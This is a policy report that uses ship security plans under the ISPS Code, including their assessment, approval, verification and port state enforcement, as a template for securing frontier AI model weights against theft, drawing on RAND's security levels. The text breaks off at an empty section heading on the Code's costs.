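# Ship security plans under the ISPS Code as a template for securing AI model weights

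## What is a ship security plan, and why compare it with protecting an AI model?

A ship security plan is a document that sets out how the crew of a particular ship and the company ashore will protect it, and what they will do when the threat rises. Since 1 July 2004, the International Ship and Port Facility Security Code (ISPS Code) has required almost every sizeable commercial ship that sails between countries to carry one. The state whose flag the ship flies, or a body acting for that state, approves the plan, and a named officer on board runs it.

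AI companies have a similar problem. The numbers that make up a trained AI model are stored in particular buildings, and anyone who copies them has the model. Security researchers have published general guidance on how strong the protection should be. Someone still has to turn that guidance into measures for a specific building, take responsibility for them, and have someone outside the company judge whether they are good enough. The shipping industry has used a similar arrangement for more than twenty years.

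### How the Code came about

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the United Nations agency that makes rules for shipping. In November 2001, two months after the attacks of 11 September, its assembly agreed unanimously to develop new security measures for ships and ports. The preamble to IMO's *International Code for the Security of Ships and of Port Facilities* (2002) describes what followed. A working group met in February 2002 and another in September, the agency's Maritime Safety Committee settled the text in December, and a diplomatic conference in London adopted it on 12 December. The Code came into effect 18 months later. IMO's *Maritime Security Manual* (2011), a draft guide for governments and industry, attributes this schedule to the urgent need for security measures.

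Because of the hurry, governments attached the Code to an existing treaty, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea of 1974 (SOLAS). A new chapter, XI-2, makes the Code binding. SOLAS was a treaty about ships, and the drafters extended it to ports because that was the quickest way to bring the measures into force. The port rules cover only the place where ship and port meet. The drafters also left out the response to an attack and any cleanup afterwards, so the Code is mostly about detecting and deterring attacks.

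The ISPS Code has two parts. Part A is mandatory and lists what governments, companies and ships must achieve. Many of its requirements are very general, such as preventing unauthorized access, keeping out unauthorized weapons and explosives, having a means of raising the alarm, basing every plan on an assessment, and holding training and drills. Part B is guidance on how to meet these requirements. Governments and companies "should", rather than "must", take it into account, and the drafters accepted that how far it applies would vary with the ship, its trade and its cargo. For example, a cruise ship with thousands of passengers and a bulk carrier with a crew of twenty both have to control who comes aboard, but they would do it differently.

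The Code covers three types of ship on international voyages: passenger ships, cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more (a measure of enclosed volume, not weight), and mobile offshore drilling units. It also covers the port facilities that serve them. Warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service are exempt. The Code also doesn't cover a ferry that never leaves its own country's waters, unless that country's government extends the rules.

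### Who answers for what

The flag state is the state where a ship is registered. Its government, which the Code calls "the Administration", must approve the ship's security plan, either directly or through a recognized security organization, a body that a government authorizes to do security work for it. The port state is the state whose port the ship is visiting, and its officers may inspect foreign ships there. Most maritime countries are flag states for their own fleets and port states for visiting foreign ships.

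The company that operates the ship must produce the plan. It designates a company security officer ashore, who must ensure that the ship is assessed, that a plan is developed from the assessment, and that the plan is submitted for approval and then kept in use. It also designates a ship security officer on board, who manages the plan day to day and is accountable to the master, the ship's captain. Under Part A, every plan must clearly state that the master has "overriding authority and responsibility" for decisions on the ship's safety and security, and may ask the company or any member government for help.

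Governments also set the ISPS level, an alert level from 1 to 3 that goes up and down with the threat, and a ship has to act on the level in force. A government may not delegate this decision, or its powers of control over foreign ships in port, to a recognized security organization.

### What model weights are, and why a thief would want them

A large AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. To train the model, a company passes huge quantities of text and other data through it and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the output improves. Training runs on a cluster of many thousands of specialized AI chips, along with storage and fast networks, usually in one data centre. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats data centres for frontier training as a distinct class of infrastructure because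 so much value is concentrated in them. Besides the weights, they hold the developer's private algorithms and training data.

The standard work on protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the American research organization RAND (2024) based partly on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND argues for starting with the weights because all the expensive inputs go into producing them. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since overtaken by other models. A thief avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is the structure the weights fit into, and a thief might be able to work it out from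 the weights.

Whoever holds the weights can also use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. That matters to the public as well as to shareholders if the model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or make a biological weapon. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a stolen training method is useful only to a group with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, whereas a stolen weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability". The owner also cannot get the file back. By 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly.

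The size of a frontier model's weights, which take up terabytes, gives defenders one advantage. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* calls the weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorize them or pass them on in conversation, and moving them out covertly is harder than moving a document. But Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that models are files, that anyone with access can copy them exactly, and that they travel easily over the internet or on consumer storage devices. Sending a few terabytes across a monitored network is a large transfer, but a person could easily carry that much data out of the building on a storage device.

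Weights are also stored and used outside the training cluster. RAND lists five settings that need protection: training, research on finished models, the company's internal use, the public service that customers reach over the internet, and installations on another organization's premises. An AI site is any single physical facility where frontier weights are stored or used. A company with one model may therefore have several AI sites, and they may be quite different from one another.

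### RAND's five security levels

The protection a system needs depends on who is trying to get in. RAND therefore first sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and existing access behind a single operation. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker that a system at each level should withstand.

| Level | Attacker class | Size of one operation | Typical attacker |
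|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, and untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers trying their luck |
| SL3 | OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
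| SL4 | OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state resources | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It also makes weaker claims for the higher levels. It says a system at SL1 "can likely thwart" amateurs, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority state operations. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts agreed fairly well on SL1 and SL2 but hardly at all on the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures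 would stop anybody, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The upper rows are therefore best read as informed judgment.

These levels are easy to confuse with the three ISPS levels, but they measure different things. An ISPS level is an alert level, which governments raise when they have reason to expect trouble and lower when that reason passes. An SL describes the protection built into a site, and it stays the same when the threat rises or falls.

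### Why set the two side by side

RAND meant its benchmarks to inform security teams, which must then adapt them to their own systems. It said explicitly that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. RAND also described a tradeoff in writing such guidance. If the guidance is too loose, an organization can follow every instruction and remain insecure. If it is too strict, the organization may focus on the checklist instead of the actual system.

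The ISPS Code combines general rules with a plan for each ship. Part A sets out what every ship must achieve, Part B gives guidance, and the plan commits one ship to particular measures, which someone outside the company must approve. The same structure seems plausible for AI, because a general rule that only authorized people may reach the weights would require different measures in a remote building used only for training than in a shared data centre that serves millions of customers an hour.

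The case for naming one person responsible for security is, if anything, stronger at an AI site than on a ship. RAND stresses that money spent closing one route to the weights does not make up for a gap in another. Excellent software security, for example, does not help if a less protected copy is stored elsewhere. Guards, network engineers, personnel staff and outside contractors each see only part of the site, so someone has to be answerable for the gaps between them.

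RAND's work also gives some support to the argument for an outside approver. RAND thought it reasonable for companies to draw up their own threat models, since they cannot safely share much of what they know. But when a theft could harm people far beyond the company, one security team's idiosyncratic view affects those people too. Flag state approval is meant to provide a second check on a private operator's judgment. It is fair to ask the shipping industry how careful that check is in practice.

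Writers on AI governance have borrowed from shipping before, but at the level of countries. Trager and colleagues propose an international body that would certify countries, "not firms or AI projects", for their oversight of AI. One of their three models for this body is the International Maritime Organization (IMO). *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho and colleagues, 2023) cites the IMO among organizations that monitor whether jurisdictions adopt best-practice rules.

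No published work appears to apply the ship security plan to an AI site, so the part-by-part comparison is original to this report and reasoned from the Code and AI security documents. The closest work in purpose is *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), which studies how American industries enforce security standards. Its cases cover chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear reactors, two sets of rules for government contractors, cloud services, health records and payment cards. None is maritime, although one of the regimes it outlines for AI would have developers submit a security plan for review and approval.

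An obvious reason to doubt that the template will work is that the Code's drafters were thinking about violence. They wrote it in the aftermath of a massacre, and one of its basic requirements is to keep weapons, incendiary devices and explosives off ships. Model weights are stolen by copying, which leaves the originals in place and the building undamaged, so the company may not find out for a long time. RAND notes that most intrusions by the more advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. The thief may also be far away. Only one of RAND's nine categories of routes to a model's weights consists of unauthorized physical access, and the methods used to guard a gangway are of little help against several of the others.

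The objection applies more to the measures in a ship's plan than to the procedure around it. Assessing a place, writing down its defences and having an outsider approve them does not depend on whether the attacker plans to bomb the place or copy its data. Shipping has begun to face the same difficulty. *From physical security to cyber resilience* (2026), a reassessment of the Code in South African ports by the law firm Clyde & Co, starts from the observation that ports which once relied on manual coordination now use connected software for vessel traffic, cargo handling and customs clearance.

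## How is a security plan made, approved and checked for one ship?

A company that wants to trade a ship internationally first studies the ship, then writes the plan and submits it for approval. An inspector comes aboard to check whether the crew is following the plan, and if the ship passes, it receives a certificate. Officials in foreign ports rely mainly on that certificate. Maritime documents cite the Code by part and paragraph, so A/8.4 is paragraph 8.4 of the mandatory Part A, and B/8.14 is paragraph 8.14 of the guidance in Part B.

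### The ship security assessment

The ship security assessment is a study of one ship's operations, threats and weaknesses. The people who carry it out need suitable skills. The company may hire a recognized security organization to do it, but the company security officer remains responsible for it, whoever does the work. Under IMO's guidance in B/8.2, the officer should prepare for the study by collecting threat information for the ports where the ship will call and, where feasible, talking to people on the ship and in those ports.

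Under A/8.4 an assessment must include at least four elements:

- the security measures, procedures and operations that already exist;
- the key operations on board that it is important to protect;
- the possible threats to those operations and how likely they are, so that the company can set priorities;
- weaknesses in the infrastructure, policies and procedures, including human factors.

The third element covers threats to the ship's operations, such as navigating or handling cargo. An assessor therefore has to understand how the ship works before judging what could go wrong.

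Under the more detailed guidance in Part B, assessors should look at the ship's structure, physical security, and radio and telecommunication systems, "including computer systems and networks", a phrase that dates from 2002. They should examine every point of access and consider how intruders, or people with a legitimate reason to be aboard, might misuse it. B/8.10 includes crew fatigue and conflicts between safety and security in its list of possible weaknesses. For example, a locked door that keeps intruders out of the engine room may also block the engineers' escape route. B/8.11 adds that the company should consider the crew's comfort and privacy when it chooses security measures, because they live on the ship for long periods.

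A/8.4 also requires an on-scene security survey, for which someone must visit the ship. B/8.14 lists seven subjects for the survey: how the crew perform their security duties, who can enter restricted areas, who can board, how the crew watch the decks and surroundings, how they control people and belongings coming aboard, how they supervise cargo and stores, and whether communications and equipment are ready for use. These closely match the seven activities that A/7.2 requires on every ship at ISPS level 1, the normal level, so the surveyor is in effect comparing the ship's existing routine with the one the Code will require.

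The assessment ends in a report that describes each vulnerability and the countermeasures that could address it. The company must review, accept and keep this report. No government has to approve the assessment separately, so the flag state may not see it until it receives the plan.

The European Commission's *Interim Guidance on Maritime Security for Member States' Competent Authorities* (2022) concentrates on points where its inspectors had found room for improvement. One is that the risk assessment must be specific to the ship, and the Commission recommends against covering only threats that apply to a whole fleet or country. It also notes that some of the necessary information has to come from the flag state, and that a company with ships under several flags should ask each government, because the threats may differ. The company should review the assessment when the ship changes its operating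 area or equipment, or after an incident, and record what it considered and concluded even if nothing changes.

### What the plan must contain

A/9.4 lists eighteen items that every plan must address. They fall roughly into five groups, though the Code prints them as a single list. The table uses the Code's numbering.

| Group | Items |
|---|---|
| Keeping people and things out | Measures against unauthorized weapons, dangerous substances and devices (1); restricted areas and how to keep people out of them (2); measures against unauthorized access to the ship (3) |
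| Responding to trouble | Response to threats and breaches, including how to keep critical operations going (4); response to government instructions at ISPS level 3 (5); evacuation (6); reporting of incidents (12) |
| People and contacts | Security duties of everyone on board (7); working with the port facility's security staff (10); name of the ship security officer (13); name and 24-hour contact details of the company security officer (14) |
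| Keeping the plan in use | Audits (8); training, drills and exercises (9); periodic review and updating (11) |
| Equipment and the silent alarm | Inspection, testing, calibration and maintenance of security equipment (15); how often to test or calibrate it (16); location of the alarm's activation points (17); instructions for using, testing and resetting the alarm (18) |

Only the first group is about barriers, and most of the list covers what people should do, whom they should call, and how the company will find out if the arrangements stop working.

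The silent alarm in the last group is the ship security alert system. SOLAS regulation XI-2/6, which the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 725/2004* (2004) reprints in an annex, requires activation points on the bridge and in at least one other place. The system sends the ship's identity and position ashore without sounding on board or alerting other ships, and it continues until someone switches it off. To help keep the locations of the activation points from hijackers, a footnote to A/9.4 lets flag states allow ships to record them in a separate document, known only to the master, the ship security officer and other senior crew whom the company chooses.

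The plan must cover all three ISPS security levels. The company must write it in the crew's working language and add a translation if that language is not English, French or Spanish. The company may keep the plan electronically if it has procedures to prevent unauthorized deletion or changes. Whether the plan is on paper or electronic, the company must protect it from unauthorized access or disclosure.

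The guidance in Part B shows how much detail a plan may need under one of the eighteen headings, access to the ship. B/9.9 says that the plan should cover every means of access identified in the assessment, such as gangways, ladders, doors, windows, mooring lines, anchor chains and cranes. For each one, the plan should set out where restrictions apply at each ISPS level and how the crew will enforce them.

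### Why two ships need two plans

According to B/9.1, the content of a plan "should vary depending on the particular ship it covers". Under B/9.3, an effective plan depends on a thorough understanding of the ship's physical and operational characteristics, including its voyage pattern, so two identical ships may need different plans if they sail to different places.

Under A/11.2.12, a company can use "sister-ship or fleet security plans", but the company security officer is responsible for ensuring that each ship's plan accurately reflects that ship's particulars. A company with ten sister ships could presumably use the same reporting procedure on all of them, but it would still have to check the access points, equipment and named officer for each ship.

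The difference is easier to see by comparing an oil tanker with a ferry that carries cars and passengers between two countries. The Code has no model plan for either, but its guidance suggests what each plan would emphasize. Few outsiders have reason to board the tanker, so its plan would focus more on the cargo and on approaches from the water. The guidance suggests restricting access to the cargo pumps, their controls, and spaces that contain dangerous goods. It also recommends keeping an up-to-date inventory of dangerous goods and their locations that the crew can check in an emergency.

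The ferry, by contrast, carries hundreds of strangers on every trip, and they have a right to be aboard. Its plan would have to explain how passengers prove their identity, such as with tickets or boarding passes, and how the crew keep arriving and departing passengers apart. It would also state how often cars are searched before loading and how unaccompanied baggage is screened. Passengers may enter restricted areas only under supervision.

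Much of this work takes place on the quay, so the ferry's plan also depends on the port. The European Commission recommends that inspectors check whether a ferry's security officer knows exactly which access controls the ship shares with the port facility. A ferry that returns to the same berth every day may also make a standing Declaration of Security, a written agreement with the port on which measures each side will carry out.

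If a company copied the tanker's plan for the ferry, all eighteen headings would be filled in, but the crew would have no useful instructions for the car deck. The Commission advises governments to discourage excessively detailed plans as well as generic ones, because they create unnecessary paperwork.

### Who approves the plan

The company must submit the plan together with the assessment it is based on (A/9.3). The European Commission says the reviewer should verify that specific measures in the plan address every issue in the assessment. A reviewer who had only the plan could check that it covered the eighteen items, but would have little idea whether the company had dealt with this ship's weaknesses.

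Many of the recognized security organizations that review plans for flag states are classification societies, private bodies that also survey ships' hulls and machinery. Their international association, IACS, has a common procedure for this work, *Procedural Requirements for ISPS Code Certification* (2024). Before authorizing an organization, a government should consider its competence. B/4.5 lists twelve criteria for this, including knowledge of ship operations, current threats and the techniques people use to get around security measures. The organization should also be able to protect sensitive material and monitor whether its own staff remain trustworthy.

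An organization may also advise a company or write its plan. But under A/9.2.1, an organization that helped prepare a ship's assessment or plan may not approve that plan. The same applies to amendments. B/9.4 adds that the approving organization should have no association with another recognized security organization that helped prepare the plan.

The rule in A/9.2.1 applies ship by ship. It prevents an organization from approving its own work, but does not prevent it from writing a plan for one customer and approving a plan for another, so approvers can also run consulting businesses.

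The crew need to be able to prove which text the reviewer approved. The Commission recommends marking every page, keeping an approval letter on board, and including an index that makes later amendments easy to trace. It also suggests marking the parts of the plan that foreign inspectors may not see without the flag state's consent.

The flag state keeps its responsibilities when it delegates work. The Commission recommends that governments audit the organizations they authorize, review a random selection of the plans those organizations approved, and send their own inspectors to ships the organizations recently verified. A/4.4 also requires governments to test how effective approved plans are, but only "to the extent they consider appropriate", so a government is free to do very little testing. The Commission distinguishes this testing from checking whether the crew follow the plan, since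 a crew could follow an ineffective plan exactly. The Commission's view is that governments may not delegate the testing.

### Verification, the certificate and later changes

Approval covers the written plan. Before the ship receives its first full certificate, officers of the flag state or a recognized security organization must also carry out a complete initial verification on board. They check that the ship's security system and equipment comply fully with the Code and the approved plan. The European Commission recommends that they interview and observe the crew and examine records.

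The word "fully" rules out a conditional pass. If a camera required by the plan does not work, the company must fix it before the ship can have its certificate. The Commission points out that neither the Code nor the European rules distinguish minor equipment failures from serious ones for this purpose. The flag state must guarantee that the verification is complete and efficient, even when someone else does it.

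These checks normally take place in person. DNV's *IMO III 10*, a classification society's account of an IMO sub-committee meeting on remote surveys, reports that this is because the data is sensitive. Remote verification is acceptable only in extraordinary circumstances.

A ship that passes receives an International Ship Security Certificate, valid for up to five years. The ship must undergo at least one intermediate verification in that time, and if there is only one, it must fall between the second and third anniversaries. The ship then undergoes a renewal verification before the next certificate is issued. The flag state may require additional checks at any point. If the certificate expires while the ship is away from the port where its verification is due, the flag state may extend it by up to three months, but only to let the ship complete its voyage to that port.

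A certificate also ends early if the company misses a required verification, if another company takes over operating the ship, or if the ship changes flag. The ship and its cameras may stay the same after a change of operator or flag, but different people are then responsible for the plan, or a different government supervises them.

Newly delivered ships, ships returning to service, and those with a new flag or operating company can get an interim certificate before their full verification. Before issuing it, the flag state or a recognized security organization must verify that the security assessment is complete and that a plan is on board, in use and submitted for approval. Crew with security duties must know them, and the company security officer must have made arrangements for the ship to pass its full verification within six months.

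The interim certificate lasts at most six months and nobody may extend it, so a ship can operate for up to six months with a plan that is still awaiting approval. A/19.4.5 forbids a government to issue another interim certificate if it judges that the company would be using consecutive certificates to avoid full compliance.

Ships change during the five years that a full certificate lasts. Under A/19.1.4, nobody may alter the security system, its equipment or the plan after a verification without the flag state's approval. A/9.5 makes this more workable by having the flag state decide which changes must wait for approval. Without it, even correcting a telephone number would require approval. Changes that need approval must be at least as effective as the measures the Code prescribes, and the ship must carry proof of their approval with its certificate.

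If equipment fails at sea, the ship can't wait for a new plan, so B/9.6 calls for an equivalent temporary measure, such as posting an extra lookout if a deck camera breaks. The flag state must be told about the measure and agree to it. The Commission treats this agreement as necessary to keep the certificate valid. It also asks governments to distinguish between amending a plan and replacing it. An amended plan keeps its original approval date, while a new plan requires a new verification and certificate.

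### What a foreign inspector may check

Ships spend much of their time far from the flag state's inspectors. Under port state control, the countries they visit can make limited checks. SOLAS regulation XI-2/9 says that an officer in a foreign port first verifies that the ship has a valid certificate, and must accept it unless there are "clear grounds for believing that the ship is not in compliance".

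B/4.32 defines clear grounds as evidence or reliable information that the ship does not meet the requirements. This may come from the officer's own professional judgement, so a valid certificate does not end the matter. IMO's examples in B/4.33 include:

- an expired certificate, or serious deficiencies in the security equipment or documents;
- a reliable complaint that the ship does not comply;
- a master or crew who do not know essential security procedures or cannot carry out a drill;
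- key members of the crew who cannot communicate with one another;
- people or goods taken on at a place that breaches the Code, without extra precautions;
- a second interim certificate that seems designed to avoid full compliance.

Port state control officers inspect foreign ships for many purposes, including safety, while "duly authorized officers" have the legal power to impose security measures under regulation XI-2/9. One person may hold both roles. According to the European Commission, a port state control officer who is not also a duly authorized officer has to call in the security authority if they find clear grounds.

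IMO's latest *Procedures for Port State Control*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, contain a new appendix on security. DNV's *IMO III 11* says the appendix clarifies how work is divided between these officials. The Bahamas Maritime Authority's *IMO Procedures for Port State Control 2025* (2026) told shipowners to expect much less tolerance for "paper compliance", where the documents are in order but the crew lack operational knowledge or do not carry out the measures effectively.

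Officers can notice a good deal while boarding. The first check in the *Guidelines on Security Aspects* (2026) of the Paris MoU, a group of European and North Atlantic port authorities, is whether there is some form of control on the walkways or access points. Many of the other checks come from Part B. The guidelines note that a ship may fall short on one of these without breaking a mandatory rule, but the shortcoming may help an officer decide whether to contact the security authority.

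These officers normally may not read the plan. A/9.8.1 makes an exception only if they have clear grounds to believe that the ship does not comply, and if reading the relevant part of the plan is the only way to verify or correct the problem. Even then, they need the consent of the master or the flag state and may read only the sections that concern the suspected failure.

Seven of the eighteen items have stronger protection. They are:

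- the restricted areas and the measures that protect them;
- the response to threats and breaches;
- the response to government instructions at ISPS level 3;
- the crew's security duties;
- the procedures for inspecting, testing and maintaining security equipment;
- the location of the silent alarm's activation points;
- the instructions for using the alarm.

The master cannot let an inspector see these seven parts unless the governments concerned agree. The restriction makes sense because most of them would be useful to an attacker, but the choice of parts is sometimes odd. For example, how the crew test their equipment is confidential, but how often they test it is not.

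Inspectors have better access to records than to the plan itself. Under B/10.1, records should be available to authorized foreign officers so they can verify that the crew are carrying out the plan. The records cover subjects including drills, incidents, breaches, changes of ISPS level, internal audits and equipment tests. An officer can read that the crew held a drill last month, ask a sailor what happened in it, and watch who checks visitors at the gangway without opening the plan.

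The arrangement protects the plan from the many officials who board a ship each year, but it also means they can judge the crew's practice much better than the plan itself. If the flag state or its delegate approved a weak plan, a port inspector may never see the weakness. The approver's independence and competence therefore matter more than they would if every port could read the whole plan.

### What happens when a ship fails

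Regulation XI-2/9 requires an officer to impose at least one control measure if the officer has clear grounds or the ship cannot produce a valid certificate. The officer may inspect, delay or detain the ship, restrict its operations or movements, or expel it from the port. The officer may instead use a lesser administrative or corrective measure. Any measure must be proportionate and may last only until the ship has corrected the problem to the port state's satisfaction.

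Port states can also act before the ship arrives. IMO describes this form of control as new and limited to security within this chapter of SOLAS. Port states may ask for the ship's certificate details, its current ISPS level and information about its last ten port calls, but not for details of its plan. If the answers give them clear grounds, officers must first try to resolve the problem with the ship and the flag state. After that they may demand a correction, send the ship to a particular place, inspect it in territorial waters, or refuse it entry. They must warn the ship before taking any of these steps, and the master may then decide not to enter the port.

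A port state may refuse entry to a ship or expel it only if there are clear grounds to believe that the ship poses an immediate threat to people or property and that no other suitable means can remove that threat. The port state should then tell the authorities at the next ports of call. A ship that is unduly detained or delayed is entitled to compensation.

When a port state takes any of the more serious measures, it must immediately inform the flag state in writing. It must also notify IMO and the recognized security organization that issued the certificate, so the body that certified the ship can learn of a failure in port. Registering a ship in a country outside SOLAS does not avoid these controls, since under B/4.45, port states should give such ships no more favourable treatment.

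### How the European Union and the United States vary the system

A European Union regulation requires member states to treat selected paragraphs of Part B, the Code's guidance, as mandatory, including those on the minimum content of assessments and plans, the qualifications of recognized security organizations and the frequency of drills. The Code only recommends that an assessment cover computer systems and networks, but the regulation requires this for ships under an EU flag. The European Commission notes that a visiting ship under another flag might not have to meet these additional requirements.

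From July 2005, the regulation also applied the mandatory rules to Class A domestic passenger ships, the class that may sail furthest from the coast. Member states then had to decide, after a risk assessment, how far to extend the rules to other domestic ships. SOLAS allows a port state to ask for security information before a ship arrives, but the EU requires its members to ask for it, normally at least 24 hours ahead, although scheduled services may be exempt.

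Member states must have "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties for breaches. The Commission does not count detention or the other control measures as penalties, so national law must provide separate ones. The Commission also inspects how member states apply the regulation. Its reports are secret, and each government has three months to set out what it is doing about any shortcomings.

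The United States implements the system through its own rules. Under 33 C.F.R. § 104.410, owners must send a "vessel security plan" to the Coast Guard's Marine Safety Center, and for a new vessel they must do so 60 days before operations begin. Instead of a plan, they may send a letter adopting an Alternative Security Program that the Coast Guard has already approved.

The same section, in FindLaw's *§ 33.104.410 Submission and approval*, allows one plan to cover several vessels of similar design and operation, but the plan must address each vessel's physical and operational characteristics. Approval lasts five years. The Code sets a five-year limit for the certificate but not for the plan's approval, so under the American rule the company must also resubmit the plan for review.

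American rules, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *33 C.F.R. Part 104*, also cover smaller ships. They apply to foreign cargo vessels of more than 100 gross register tons, whereas the ISPS Code starts at 500 gross tonnage. They add separate requirements for ferries and other passenger vessels, and for cruise ships. The U.S. Coast Guard's *NVIC 04 03*, a circular on enforcing the rules, says a ship that complies with them also satisfies the ISPS Code, except that it must add information about its silent alarm.

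## Has the ISPS Code made shipping more secure?

Most shipping companies complied with the Code quickly, and inspectors now rarely detain a ship over its security. There is much less evidence on whether terrorists, thieves and stowaways find it harder to get aboard than they did before 2004.

### What inspectors have found

Port states started checking ships for compliance as soon as the Code came into force. From July to September 2004, authorities in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region ran a joint campaign using a common questionnaire that covered certificates, access control, ISPS levels, port records and drills. Officers also checked whether crews knew their security procedures and could communicate with one another.

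Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2004* (2005) gives the results for the Asia-Pacific group, which works much like the Paris MoU. Its members carried out 5,253 inspections and detained 55 ships for security failures, or about 1% of inspections. The detention rate for all reasons was 5.9%. Members also expelled 11 ships and restricted the operations of 16. Companies had some warning, because officers had checked ships over the previous three months and issued letters to those that weren't ready.

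According to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2004*, compliance in Europe was better than inspectors had expected. They detained many ships in the first month over certificate problems but found no major security risks.

The initial rate was slightly higher in the United States. Marine Link's *USCG Port State Control Report* (2005) recorded 6,087 security inspections in the second half of 2004, after which officers detained, turned away or expelled 92 ships. The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics counted 51 such actions in 2005 and 35 in 2006. From 2012 to 2019 there were 6 to 11 a year, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Port State Control in the United States 2023 Annual Report* (2024). Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* shows a similar decline.

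| Inspectors and period | Serious security actions | Share of inspections |
|---|---|---|
| United States, July to December 2004 | 92 | 1.5% |
| United States, 2006 | 35 | 0.4% |
| United States, 2019 | 7 | 0.08% |
| Tokyo MOU members, July to September 2004 | 55 (detentions only) | 1% |
| Tokyo MOU members, 2025 | 19 (detentions only) | 0.05% |

Lesser failures are also uncommon. Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 327 security deficiencies in 16,474 inspections, down from 422 two years earlier, although the total number of deficiencies rose by 9% over those two years. Inspectors recorded almost five times as many deficiencies in fire doors and similar openings alone.

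Some of this decline is probably real. Missing or faulty certificates caused many of the early detentions, and companies could fix that problem permanently. But the 2004 figures also reflect an especially hard search for security failures, and how hard officers look greatly affects how many they find. In 2023 the U.S. Coast Guard asked its officers to examine four subjects more closely, one after another. In three of these campaigns, including the one on cybersecurity, the number of deficiencies they issued doubled, though the ships had presumably changed very little.

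Results also vary widely between countries. In 2025 Japanese officers found security deficiencies in 208 of 4,014 inspections and South Korean officers in 158 of 1,876. Peru's officers found none in 1,554. Australia reported one in 2,769, although its inspectors are otherwise strict and detained 4.8% of the ships they inspected for other reasons. This may be because Australia's Department of Home Affairs regulates ship security, while a separate safety authority carries out port state control. Differences this large are unlikely to come from the ships alone, so a low count is weak evidence that the ships visiting a country are secure.

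Outsiders have also lost some of the data they need to study this. Since 2020, the American annual reports have combined safety and security in their performance figures. The U.S. Coast Guard's public *MISLE Deficiency Data Report* omits security items. The European Commission's published guidance describes the kinds of weakness its inspectors have found, but not how common they are.

### A closer look at American ports

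The most revealing public review of the system covers ports, which the Code regulates in a similar way to ships. In *Maritime Security* (2008), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined how the Coast Guard inspected American port facilities. Its staff analysed inspection records from 2004 to 2006 and visited seven of the Coast Guard's 35 sectors, where they interviewed inspectors and security officials at 29 facilities.

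Coast Guard officers found deficiencies in about a third of their inspections. Problems with access control, such as unlocked gates, made up 18% of the deficiencies in 2006, and poor record-keeping made up 17%. Facilities corrected more than 80% of all deficiencies without a formal warning, a fine or any other enforcement action.

A third is far more than the 2.8% of Tokyo MOU inspections that found a security deficiency in 2025, though the two figures come from different places and periods and aren't directly comparable. American facility inspectors check whether a facility is following its Coast Guard-approved plan, while foreign inspectors normally aren't allowed to read a ship's plan. If that explains even part of the gap, ships may have many security failures that port inspectors never notice.

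GAO also could not establish whether the Coast Guard had carried out all the required inspections. Officials estimated that about 3,200 facilities needed an annual inspection, but their database contained only 2,126 inspections for 2006. Field units said they had done them all, and headquarters suggested that some had been delayed or not recorded. Some units had done the additional spot checks by driving past the facility. New guidance then required officers to go on site.

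The Coast Guard had never assessed whether its inspection programme was effective. For example, local units could decide for themselves when to impose a fine, but headquarters had little or no information on which approach worked better. GAO recommended an assessment, and the department responsible for the Coast Guard agreed.

### Why the number of attacks settles little

There were very few terrorist attacks on ships before the Code took effect in 2004, so it is hard to judge the Code by comparing the number of attacks before and after. In October 2002 suicide bombers drove a boat full of explosives into the French oil tanker *Limburg* off Yemen. In February 2004 a bomb on the *SuperFerry 14* in the Philippines killed 116 people, but the ferry was on a domestic voyage, so the Code would not have covered it.

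When attacks are this rare, a period without any may just be luck. If attacks on ships covered by the Code happened once every five years on average, and the Code had no effect, there would still be about a one in seven chance of a decade without an attack.

There is also no good control group. Almost every large ship on international voyages came under the Code on the same day, and the ships left out, such as domestic ferries and small cargo vessels, differ in many ways. Governments also expanded naval patrols, shared more intelligence and screened more containers in the same years, so a simple before-and-after comparison would count the effects of those measures as effects of the Code.

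Stowaways and thieves often have to get past the same gangway watch as a terrorist would, and cases are common enough to count. The counts are still hard to interpret, because the number of stowaways depends on migration and port policing, and a crew that searches more carefully will find more of them. Drug smugglers may have help from a sailor or dockworker whom the gangway watch is supposed to let through.

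Detention figures have a different weakness. An officer can easily tell that a certificate has expired or that the crew missed a drill, but testing whether the ship would keep out an intruder requires someone to try to board without permission. Governments decide for themselves how much to test approved plans, and they have an obvious reason not to publish the results.

### What the Code cost

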